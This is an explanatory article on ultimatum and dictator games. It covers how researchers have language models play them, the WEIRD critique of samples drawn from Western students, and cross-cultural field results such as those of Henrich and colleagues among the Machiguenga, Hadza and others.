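# Ultimatum and dictator games played by language models, and what they show about people outside Western, educated populations

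## The two games and how a language model plays them

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are short experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists use them to study how much people care about fairness when it costs them money. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models play both games. These models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a text. Some of their answers resemble the choices of human players, so some researchers have tried using the models in place of people in pilot studies.

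### The rules, and what self-interest predicts

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, such as $10, with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each player takes the proposed amount. If the responder rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The players cannot bargain, they play only one round, and neither knows who the other is. The offer is the share that would go to the responder, so a proposer who suggests keeping $7 and giving $3 is offering 30%. In the dictator game, the first player also decides how to divide the money, but the other player cannot reject the division.

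The German economist Werner Güth ran the first ultimatum experiment with two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, and the three published it in 1982. According to Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, the money for the experiment came from a 1977 workshop that brought together game theorists and social psychologists, and Güth wanted the simplest model of bargaining that still involved some strategy.

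If both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other, we can predict their choices by working backwards from the last move. A responder offered $1 can take it or get nothing, so they accept, as they would any other positive amount. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest positive sum the rules allow, which is $1 if the players deal in whole dollars and one cent if they deal in cents. In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse, so the dictator gives nothing.

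Güth and Kocher point out that the ultimatum game has an equilibrium for every possible division of the money. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. For example, if a responder plans to reject anything under $5, the proposer's best reply is to offer $5, and the responder then loses nothing by having that plan. Predicting the smallest offer requires ruling out plans that rest on empty threats. The threat to reject anything under $5 is empty because a responder who wanted only money would accept $3 if actually offered it.

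### What students do

Students play differently. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) summarise the usual findings from student populations in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*. In the ultimatum game, the mean offer is between 40% and 45%, and the most common offer is almost always 50%. Responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, the mean gift is usually between 20% and 30%, but the most common gift is typically zero. Many players keep everything and others give a good deal, so few give close to the mean. Dictator results also vary more from one experiment to the next.

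Larger collections of data show similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The median sum at stake was $10. For the dictator game, the standard reference is Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, which found that people give away about 28% on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, use that figure as their human benchmark for language models. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found it robust, with one important exception. They found that people give less when the rules also let the dictator take money from the other player, an effect Engel had not found significant.

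Raising the sum changes how people play less than one might expect. Henrich and colleagues report that responders in the United States were still willing to refuse a 20% offer when the whole sum was $400. The source of the money matters more. In most sessions, players are simply given it. When Güth and a colleague instead auctioned off the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Almost no proposers then offered an equal split, and offers settled around a third of the sum.

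### Generosity and the fear of rejection

A proposer who offers $4 or $5 out of $10 may like fair divisions, may want to avoid rejection, or both. Responders reject an offer of $2 about half the time, so a proposer who makes it keeps $8 in half of all games and averages $4. Almost nobody refuses an offer of $5, which leaves the proposer with $5. An offer of $4 earns more on average if more than five responders in six accept it. A proposer with no generosity but a realistic idea of how responders behave would therefore still offer a lot, and Güth and Kocher put the most profitable offer at either 40% or an equal split. For this reason, Henrich et al. (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, treat an ultimatum offer as a mixture of social motives and a guess about the chance of rejection.

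The dictator game removes the chance of rejection but keeps the social motives for giving. If students give 20% to 30% as dictators and offer 40% to 45% as proposers, the difference of 10 to 25 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the responder's power to reject adds to offers. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) tested this directly in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* by running both games with and without real payment. With real money, the results of the two games differed significantly, and the team concluded that fairness alone could not explain why proposers offer as much as they do. Doubling the sum did not change the result.

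The subtraction is only rough because it compares group averages, not the motives of any one proposer. Dictators are also usually anonymous to the other player but often not to the experimenter, so some of their apparent generosity may be a wish to look decent to the experimenter.

### Asking responders in advance

In an ordinary session, a responder reacts to one offer. Most proposers offer 40% or 50%, so the experimenter sees few reactions to low offers, which are the interesting ones. The strategy method avoids this problem by asking each responder, before they learn the actual offer, which of the possible offers they would accept. Henrich et al. asked about every offer in steps of 10%, and the answers were binding. Other experimenters ask only for a minimum acceptable offer, which assumes that anyone who accepts 30% would also accept 40%. That is nearly always true, though a few responders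 reject offers above half.

The strategy method, in which people respond to a list of hypothetical offers, goes back to the German economist Reinhard Selten in 1967. Evidence is mixed on whether people answer these offers as they would a real one. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons across many kinds of games; 16 showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine were unclear. When the results differed, people tended to punish less under the strategy method.

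In the ultimatum game, though, the evidence suggests that responders, if anything, reject more often under the strategy method. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, randomly assigned online responders to one method or the other, and those who filled in the full list accepted about 20 percentage points less often. In a laboratory experiment with 418 people, the gap was 18 points after allowing for the size of the offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues had also found responders less willing to accept offers under the strategy method. However, *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants, found no sign that the method altered responders' preferences in a simplified ultimatum game with only two possible choices. It seems wise not to treat rejection rates from the two methods as the same measurement. This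 matters for language models because researchers often question them with a version of the strategy method and then compare the answers with human data from either method.

### Turning a model into a player

An LLM agent is a large language model to which researchers give the rules of a game and a role, and whose answer they count as a move. The input text, called the prompt, usually has two parts for chat models: a system prompt with standing instructions and a user prompt with the request itself. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a very short dictator game. The system prompt describes the model as a decision maker with another player as its partner. The user prompt asks the model to divide $100 and to reply only with a whole number, the amount for the other player. A reply of 30 is a gift of 30%.

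This is a default agent, meaning one without any description of who it is supposed to be. A persona prompt supplies that description, which can be as short as one word. The same paper also runs its dictator game with "generous" or "selfish" placed before "decision maker". *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) has one model play the ultimatum game in its standard form, then as a man, then as a woman. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) use a much longer description. They insert a profile of a whole society and instruct the model to answer as a representative member of it.

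Even many default agents already have an agreeable character of sorts, because they start from the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". Einwiller and colleagues used that sentence as their baseline and compared it with other system prompts, from an empty one to the long instructions that companies write for their commercial chatbots. Some of the long prompts noticeably changed the split.

The same prompt can produce different answers because a language model's text is partly random. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities before the draw. Foster (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Mix?* that temperatures below one concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, temperatures above one spread it out,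 and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. A token with probability *p* at temperature 1 gets a weight of *p* to the power 1/*T* at temperature *T*, and the software then rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, if a model answers "5" with probability 0.8 and "3" with probability 0.2 at temperature 1, the probability of "5" rises to about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at temperature 2.

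Researchers therefore ask many times, often at a temperature of 1, and report the distribution of answers. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral wordings of the dictator game with $10 at stake and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and condition. Using several wordings makes the results less dependent on any one phrasing. Researchers can no longer always set the temperature. Foster could set it on only some of the commercial models in his experiment. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of software documentation, lists recent models that return an error when a programmer sends a temperature and others that ignore it without warning, so a paper could report a setting that had no effect.

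Researchers then have to turn the model's answer into a move. A bare number needs no interpretation, but asking for one leaves the model no room to give reasons or decline. Einwiller and colleagues let their models reply freely, then had each model convert its own reply into a fixed record of how much it kept and how much it gave, dropping refusals and unusable records. González Bonorino and colleagues asked for a yes or a no to each split from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and repeated each question 100 times. For a responder, this resembles the strategy method. For a proposer or a dictator, it differs from the task people face, because a person names one amount, while a model can say yes to several splits or to none. A count of yeses at 50% is therefore not quite the same measure as the share of players who offered 50%, and the two should be compared with caution.

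### How this differs from a session with people

Language models play these games without real money. Henrich et al. set the stakes for their human participants at one day's local wage, taught each of them the rules one to one and tested their understanding before play. González Bonorino and colleagues likewise make $10 represent a day's work, but only by saying so in the prompt. Nearly all the human studies one might compare with a model used real payment, and Oosterbeek and colleagues deliberately excluded hypothetical stakes from their analysis. Unpaid human play would not be an easy substitute, because Forsythe and colleagues could not replicate their own ultimatum results when they did not pay the players.

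There is usually no real partner either. The other player in a dictator game exists only in the prompt, so nobody gains or loses money from the model's choice. Experimental economists have a rule against deceiving human participants in this way, so a human dictator can normally assume the recipient is real.

The most easily overlooked difference between human and model players is that a hundred answers from one model all come from a single player. When a hundred students play, the spread of their offers reflects differences between people, such as upbringing and temper. The model's answers are draws from one set of probabilities, and their spread depends partly on a temperature setting. That spread can be close to zero. In a different two-player game, Foster found that one model made the same choice in all 40 repetitions of most versions of the prompt. More repetitions give a more precise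 estimate of how that model answers that prompt, but they do not add people to the sample.

Researchers have mostly compared language models' play with that of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. When a model's offers and rejections match those of WEIRD players, is that also evidence of how people elsewhere would play?

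## The critique of Western, educated samples

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan introduced the term WEIRD in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), a review of experiments from across psychology and economics. Researchers usually cite it for the general complaint that psychologists study too few kinds of people. The review in fact makes four separate claims:

1. Most participants in behavioural research come from a narrow slice of humanity.
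2. Populations differ in many of the behaviours that researchers study.
3. WEIRD people are often at the extreme end of the range.
4. Nobody can yet tell in advance which findings hold everywhere.

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan name two situations in which it is safe to generalise from a narrow sample. Suppose every psychology experiment had used students from one university in Ohio. If people everywhere behaved alike in those experiments, the students would have served as well as anyone. If people differed but the students happened to fall near the middle, the results would miss the spread but would still be roughly right for a typical person. Henrich and his colleagues therefore need to show that people vary as well as that the samples are narrow, and their case is strongest where the people sampled are unusual.

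Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone can check how narrow the samples are by counting participants in journal articles. To show variation, researchers have to run the same experiment in at least two populations. They need many more to show that WEIRD people are outliers, because with only two, either could be the outlier. The claim about prediction concerns what researchers know, so a good theory of which behaviours vary could make it false while leaving the others true.

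### Who takes part

The counts in the 2010 paper come from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who surveyed leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. He found that 68% of samples came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which held 12% of the world's population. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 67% of the American samples were made up only of psychology undergraduates. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person outside the West. They judged that participants in experimental economics were not much more diverse, but credited economists with starting to look beyond these groups.

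In *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett repeated Arnett's earlier count in the same six journals for 2014 to 2018 and found that the American share of samples had fallen to 62%. European samples made up most of the difference, rising from 13% to 17%, so the samples were still almost as Western as before. Asia supplied 4%, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East each supplied 1% or less.

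Even that modest fall depends on the counting method, because articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* often report several samples. American samples made up 60% of the journal's total when each country was counted once per article, as Arnett had done, and 74% when every sample was counted. The share of the journal's American studies that used students fell much more clearly, from 67% to 39%. Many researchers had switched to Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Its workers are somewhat more diverse than students, but still younger and better educated than the general population.

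More recent audits find slow change at best. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) examined 1,217 studies published in six leading psychology journals in 2024 and found that 59% of the samples were American. The American share varies between journals, so a fall of three points between two audits could reflect the choice of journals as much as a change in practice. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,293 samples from five British Psychological Society journals from 2021 to 2023. About 68% of the samples were Western, 19% came from the rest of the world, and 13% were in articles that did not give the participants' country. Without that 13%, the Western share is about 78%.

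*Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 articles in the journal *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024, found that researchers had become more careful about how far they generalised but had made limited progress in broadening where their participants came from.

These audits all cover prominent journals, so they probably make psychology as a whole look narrower than it is. *WEIRD psychological science*, a study of more than 900,000 authors, found that authors from WEIRD countries were more common in higher-impact journals. Still, these journals have the most influence on what psychologists believe.

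### Illusions, games, reasoning and the self

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan begin their evidence of variation between populations with vision, where most people would expect the least variation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrow-like fins at their ends. In the 1960s, a team of anthropologists and psychologists tested people in 16 societies by lengthening one line until the two looked equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer. San foragers of the Kalahari needed no measurable difference, so they did not experience the illusion. The team suggested that people learn to see the lines as unequal by growing up in carpentered rooms with square corners.

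By the mid-1990s, some researchers took the results of ultimatum games with students as evidence of motives that evolution had given to everyone. In 2000, Nowak, Page and Sigmund built an evolutionary model of the game. Under the game's standard rules, the model did not produce the offers and rejections typical of students. It did once players could learn how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds. The researchers concluded that humans had evolved to care about fairness because reputations matter.

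Later field studies in 23 small-scale societies found a much wider range of play. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan ask what would have happened if the modellers had been Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon who make low offers. The first model, which left out reputation, would have fitted the data, so the modellers would have had no reason to add it. A narrow sample can therefore skew an average and also change which theory looks correct.

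The paper also discusses reasoning and self-concept. When asked which objects belong together, Americans tend to choose things of the same category, such as a notebook and a magazine, while Chinese participants more often choose things used together, such as a notebook and a pencil. Farmers in Chile and Tanzania sort objects much as the Chinese participants do. In one survey, 94% of American professors rated themselves better than average. This tendency is weaker in most non-Western samples and is often absent or reversed in East Asia.

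### How unusual are WEIRD people?

The Müller-Lyer results are very strong evidence that American students are outliers, since the students differed significantly from every other society tested. Many of the other comparisons involve only Westerners and East Asians, so they show that the two groups differ, but not which is closer to the rest of humanity.

American results in these games depend on which Americans play. The offers at or near the top of the range came from a sample of adults who were not students. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan also report dictator games in Missouri in which non-student adults gave away 47% on average, while first-year students gave 32%. Students are further from the rest of the world than other Americans are on measures of individualism, but in the dictator game they are closer to the less generous societies. Since students supply most of the data on these games,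 a sample can be thoroughly WEIRD without being at the extreme of the range.

A sceptic could also suspect that the authors chose cases that suit their argument. They reply that they looked for behaviours that researchers had treated as universal and had also tested in diverse populations, and that they listed the similarities they found. They concede that nobody has compared populations on most of what psychologists study. I think the outlier claim is well supported for particular tasks, but there is no way to measure how often Western, educated samples are outliers overall.

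### Telling in advance what people share

Some findings hold widely. People in very different societies recognise the basic facial expressions of emotion, and the same five broad dimensions of personality turn up among students in most of 51 countries. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan say that a full accounting would probably turn up many similarities. Their critique is that researchers can't identify the shared processes without testing them, so the existence of such processes doesn't count against it.

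No obvious pattern separates the results that vary between populations from those that do not. The project that tested the Müller-Lyer illusion also tested an illusion based on perspective drawing, and susceptibility to it varied little. An experiment with students in many industrialised countries used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish one another. After allowing for age, sex and other background differences, students everywhere were similarly willing to punish people who contributed too little. In about half of the samples, though, many also punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had, which students in places like Zurich and the United States almost never do. Someone who had seen only the Zurich results could not have told which finding would hold elsewhere.

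Studying children or other apes, who have had little exposure to adult human culture, doesn't remove the need to compare adults across cultures. Some people remember where things are relative to their own bodies ("on my left"), and others relative to the surroundings ("to the north"). Great apes, German four-year-olds and adult speakers of Hai||om, a language of Namibian foragers, use the surroundings, while Dutch eight-year-olds and adults use their own bodies. A researcher who had studied only apes and Hai||om speakers would have found consistent results across species and ages, but would have been wrong about the Dutch.

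Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan conclude that researchers do not yet have a principled way to predict which findings generalise, and that their intuitions about this have a poor record. They suggest that the intuitions are poor because most researchers are WEIRD themselves.

### Does every study need a diverse sample?

Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, objects that much of psychology does not try to generalise across peoples. Suppose a theory predicts that people rely more on stereotypes when their minds are busy. An experimenter tests this by having some students count backwards by thirteens while forming an impression of a stranger. If the theory is right, these students should stereotype more than students who aren't counting. The result can support or undermine the theory without the experimenter claiming anything about the rest of humanity. Sherman admits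 that psychologists often write as if they had shown something about all people, but thinks they should fix the wording rather than the sample.

Diverse samples also leave other gaps. Counting backwards may not represent every kind of mental load, and one questionnaire may not capture stereotyping in general. Testing other tasks and measures takes time and money that could go to testing other peoples, but Sherman thinks it often matters more for a theory. Adding two or three cultures to a study also leaves hundreds untested, and a difference between two groups explains little until someone finds the psychological process behind it.

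Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan had already granted part of this. They write that any sample will do to show that a behaviour exists. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, for example, needed only some people who broke the rules of rational choice to show that humans do not always follow them. But they add that a theory of human behaviour must eventually account for any variation, and the ultimatum game shows why. Nowak and his co-authors were doing basic research and their model matched the student data, but the problem came from treating those data as facts about all humans.

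The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Sherman accepts that applied research needs participants from the population where the results will be used. The defence of convenience samples therefore does not cover forecasts of how people in a particular country or village would divide money, because those forecasts are claims about those people.

### A label with two sides

Another criticism is that the WEIRD label divides everyone into just two groups. It treats Swedes, Texans and Italians as interchangeable, and it puts an office worker in Tokyo together with a forager in Tanzania, though the two may have nothing else in common. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, points out that the usual participants were not even a cross-section of the West, since most were white, middle-class American students.

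Dividing countries into WEIRD and non-WEIRD has affected research findings. Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018, repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries. The researchers scored each country on the five WEIRD traits, combined the scores and divided the countries into two groups at the mean. Only three of the 28 effects differed reliably between the groups. Other researchers have since cited the project as evidence that culture makes little difference.

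Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, dispute that reading. Their team includes all three researchers who wrote the 2010 paper. They note that 39% of the participants were in the United States and that the rest came largely from universities, so even the "less WEIRD" samples were fairly WEIRD. Splitting the samples at the mean grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with neighbouring Uruguay. Simulations showed that a project with this design had little chance of detecting cultural differences. About half of the effects also failed to replicate at all, so they could hardly be expected to vary between places.

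A reanalysis of the Many Labs 2 data with better measures of culture found only slightly larger differences, and the overall conclusion stood. The reanalysis is therefore no evidence that culture matters, though Many Labs 2 is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that the label was only meant to raise awareness and should not serve as a theory or a scale. The 2010 paper supports this. It compares industrialised with small-scale societies, Western with other industrialised societies, Americans with other Westerners, and students with other Americans. It also warns against reading these comparisons as steps along a single line, though most of these points were lost as the acronym spread.

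They also fault Many Labs 2 for choosing its experiments without a theory of which effects should vary. This criticism is slightly inconsistent with the 2010 claim that nobody can predict what generalises. Perhaps theory can help in particular cases, even though no general rule exists.

### Measuring cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, replace the yes-or-no label with a number for how far apart two populations are. They adapt the fixation index, which population geneticists use to measure how much two populations differ in their gene variants. They treat survey questions as genes and the answers as variants.

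For one question, the distance between two populations is (*T* − *W*) / *T*, where *W* is the chance that two random people from the same population answer differently, and *T* is the chance that two random people from the pooled populations do. Suppose that a third of one population and two-thirds of another, equally large, answer yes. Within each population, two people disagree with probability 4/9. In the pool, half the people say yes, so two people disagree with probability 1/2. The distance is (1/2 − 4/9) / (1/2), or about 0.11. It would be 0 if both populations had the same share of yeses, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. The overall cultural distance is the average across all questions.

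The answers come from the World Values Survey, which asks people about topics such as family, religion, work and politics. The team used responses from about 170,000 people in 80 countries, surveyed between 2005 and 2014. They merged answers like "agree" and "strongly agree" because people in some countries choose the strongest option more readily than people in others. Some of the resulting distances are below.

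| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

By this measure, Sweden is as far from the United States as Japan is, and Zambia is closer than either. This is difficult to reconcile with a simple division between WEIRD countries and the rest. All distances from the United States and from China are below 0.3, which the team takes as a sign that people across the world are more alike than different.

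The distance scale isn't linear, so 0.2 is not twice as large a difference as 0.1. Two countries at the same distance from the United States can still differ from each other. Sweden and Colombia are 0.261 apart, although they are about equally far from the United States and about equally far from China. National figures also don't show regional differences. The average distance between regions is 0.11 within India and only 0.01 within the United States.

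Distance from the United States correlates with differences in behaviour. In more distant countries, for example, people returned fewer lost wallets (a correlation of −0.53) and gave less blood. Distance from the United States also correlates with many standard psychological measures, such as individualism, that distance from China does not. Americans may really be psychological outliers. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that Western researchers may also have mostly studied traits that strike Westerners as remarkable. Long-term orientation, a measure of how much a society plans for the future, correlates more strongly with distance from China (−0.55) than with distance from the United States (−0.23). If Chinese psychologists had written most of the textbooks, the Chinese might look like the outliers. Both explanations could be true, and the team says that settling the matter will take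 more diverse researchers as well as more diverse samples.

Other researchers have started to use the measure. *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World?*, an audit of research on organisations, uses distance from the United States as an index of how WEIRD a sample is. In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) trained models to guess a respondent's country from their survey answers. This quite different method reproduced the earlier pattern of distances from the United States and China.

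Muthukrishna and colleagues did not check the measure against how people play the ultimatum or dictator game. Because the survey samples whole countries, the measure has no figure for small-scale societies such as the Tsimane of Bolivia or the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. The data do not include either country.

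## How people in other societies play

In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game among the Machiguenga, who grow manioc, hunt and fish in the forests of the Peruvian Amazon. In earlier experiments, students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Ljubljana and the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta had offered a little under half on average and often refused low offers. The Machiguenga offered 26% on average, and only one responder refused.

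### The Machiguenga and a matched group in Los Angeles

In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, Henrich (2000) describes the Machiguenga as having almost no experience of dealing with strangers. Families produce their own food and clothing and rarely cooperate with other families. Henrich explained the game to the first players in Spanish, and a local teacher explained it again in Machiguenga. Everyone also heard the rules in private and had to answer two practice questions correctly before playing. Several people couldn't answer them correctly after more than half an hour, so Henrich left them out.

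Each pair divided 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired local people. The most common offer was 15%. Ten of the 21 proposers offered less than 20%, and responders accepted nine of those ten offers.

To check whether his procedure had caused the low offers, Henrich repeated the experiment with anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their department had about 70 adults, as many as the Machiguenga village, and the students also knew Henrich and expected to see him again. He set the stake at $160, about 2.3 days' pay for a student marking papers, and used the same instructions, examples and test questions. The 15 student proposers offered 48% on average, most often exactly half, and nobody refused. The procedure differed in that Henrich had a local assistant in Peru but worked alone in Los Angeles.

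In interviews after the games, some Los Angeles students who had offered half said they had considered offering less and thought most people would have accepted it, but didn't want to risk a refusal. The few Machiguenga in Peru who offered half called it fair and were sure that others in the village would have accepted less, so fear of refusal does not explain their offers. Machiguenga responders who received low offers mostly thought they had been unlucky not to be proposers, and several said they would accept any amount.

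### Fifteen small-scale societies

The Machiguenga could have been an exception. In 1997, 12 experienced field researchers met with economists to adapt the games for remote places where many people cannot read. They ran the games in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries: three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of small farmers. Henrich and colleagues published the combined results in 2005. The ultimatum game was played by 564 pairs, for stakes worth at least a day's local wage. Mean offers ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Eight of the groups are listed below.

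| Society | Country and livelihood | Pairs | Mean offer | Most common offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia, whaling and trade | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20* |
| Aché | Paraguay, gardening and foraging | 51 | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma | Kenya, herding | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 25 | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
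| Tsimane | Bolivia, gardening | 70 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Tanzania, foraging | 55 | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Peru, gardening | 21 | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |

*In Lamalera, the researcher showed responders made-up offers of 10% to 50% in place of the real ones.

Refusals varied as much as offers did. The Aché refused no offers, but nearly all of their offers were close to half, so they had little reason to refuse. The Tsimane also refused none, though almost half of their offers were 30% or less. The Hadza made low offers too, but they refused nine of the 21 offers that were 20% or less. Two societies with fairly similar average offers can therefore differ on what a responder should accept.

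Some Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half, and responders turned down these offers about as often as offers below half. Students almost never behave this way. In this region, a person who accepts a gift owes the giver a favour, and the giver may call it in at an awkward time or as support in a political dispute. People therefore often decline large gifts they did not ask for. The mean Au offer, 43%, is well within the usual student range of 40% to 45%, so anyone who compared only averages would conclude that the Au play like students.

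Averages are just as misleading in the dictator game, which researchers ran in three of the societies. The mean gifts were 31% among the Orma, 20% among the Hadza and 32% among the Tsimane, close to the 20% to 30% typical of students. But students most often give nothing, while few or none of the players in these three societies gave nothing.

### Were proposers just avoiding refusals?

For groups in which responders refused some offers, Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would have earned a proposer the most money on average. The mean offer was higher than this in each of these groups, and clearly higher in about half of them. The Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania came closest to the most profitable offer.

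Proposers probably did not offer extra simply because they disliked risk and wanted a safe result. The team calculated how strong that dislike would have to be to explain the offers. Apart from the Hadza and the Sangu farmers, the least extreme case was the Shona of Zimbabwe, who would have had to value an even chance of winning $9 at about four cents. People that averse to risk could not run a farm or a household. When researchers tested the Sangu and the Mapuche of Chile with gambles, both groups liked risk.

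Pessimism about refusals explains the offers better. In six groups, the mean offer was just above the offer that would have paid best under the most pessimistic estimate of refusals consistent with the data. Among the Machiguenga, the mean offer was 26%, and the best-paying offer under that estimate was 25%. Proposers seem to have guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse and offered slightly more. This can't be true of every proposer, though, because the Machiguenga who offered half told Henrich that they expected people to accept less.

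### Cooperation, markets and the size of offers

The researchers had expected people to be fairer in societies where they deal more with others outside the family in daily life. To test this, they ranked the societies on two scales. "Payoffs to cooperation" is how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. It is low for the Machiguenga and high in Lamalera, where hunting a whale takes a large crew. "Aggregate market integration" combines how often people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how much political decision-making happens above the household.

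The method of ranking was homely. The field researchers stood in a line, compared the society each had studied with those of their neighbours, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. They then fitted an equation to the mean offers:

mean offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × payoffs to cooperation + 0.012 × aggregate market integration

The Machiguenga score 1 for cooperation and 4.5 for markets, so the equation gives an offer of 0.261 + 0.021 + 0.054, or about 34%. They offered 26%. Lamalera scores 7 and 9, which gives 0.261 + 0.147 + 0.108, or about 52%, compared with an actual 57%. The equation puts the two societies in the right order but understates the difference between them.

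The equation is less accurate for two neighbouring peoples in Ecuador, the Achuar and the Quichua, who live in the same community and often intermarry. Their scores for markets and cooperation are nearly identical, so it predicts offers of about 31% for each. The Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. Markets and cooperation do not explain this gap, and neither do the responders, because the researcher paired players at random across the two groups, so both faced the same chance of a refusal.

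The two scales account for roughly half of the variation in the groups' *mean* offers, with an adjusted R-squared of 47%. R-squared is the share of the variation that an equation accounts for. It is zero if the equation's predictions are no better than the overall average and 100% if they are all exactly right. Adding even an irrelevant variable raises R-squared slightly, especially with so few societies, and the adjusted version corrects for this.

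The two scales explain much less of the variation in individual offers than in group means. Group membership explains only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, because people typically differ from their own group's mean by nearly three times as much as group means differ from one another. The two scales capture about half of that 12%, or roughly 6% of the individual variation. Averaging removes most of the variation within groups, so a variable can predict group means well even if it predicts individual offers badly.

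None of the personal characteristics that the researchers recorded, including sex, age, schooling, relative wealth and involvement in markets, predicted offers once they allowed for group membership. People who worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours in six of the societies, and the Orma were the only clear exception. If markets make people fairer, they seem to do so by changing what a whole community expects. Fairness could also encourage markets, since trade is easier among people who already treat strangers fairly. Henrich and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which way the effect runs.

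### A second round with better measurements

Henrich et al. ran a second project, published in 2010, with 2,148 people in 15 populations, five of which had taken part before. The populations ranged from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Accra, Ghana, and residents of rural Missouri. This time, all of the researchers followed one protocol. They drew random samples of adults, had each script translated back into English to check it, and did not deceive anyone.

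Henrich et al. also replaced the ranking of markets with a measurement. They asked households what they had eaten in the past 24 hours and how much of it they had bought, converted the amounts into calories, and averaged the results for each community. Market integration is the percentage of calories that came from purchases, which was zero for the Hadza and 100% in Accra and Missouri.

Participants played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third game with a bystander. The bystander received half as much money as the other two players had to divide, and could spend a fifth of it to make the first player lose three times what the bystander spent. The table gives results from the first two games for nine of the populations. The last column is the average lowest offer that responders said they would accept.

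| Population | Calories bought | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 0% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 1% | 41% | 44% | 20% |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 7% | 26% | 27% | 7% |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 24% | 41% | 51% | 25% |
| Gusii (Kenya) | 28% | 33% | 40% | 38% |
| Maragoli (Kenya) | 43% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Samburu (Kenya) | 69% | 40% | 35% | 6% |
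| Accra (Ghana) | 100% | 42% | 44% | 13% |
| Rural Missouri (United States) | 100% | 47% | 48% | 28% |

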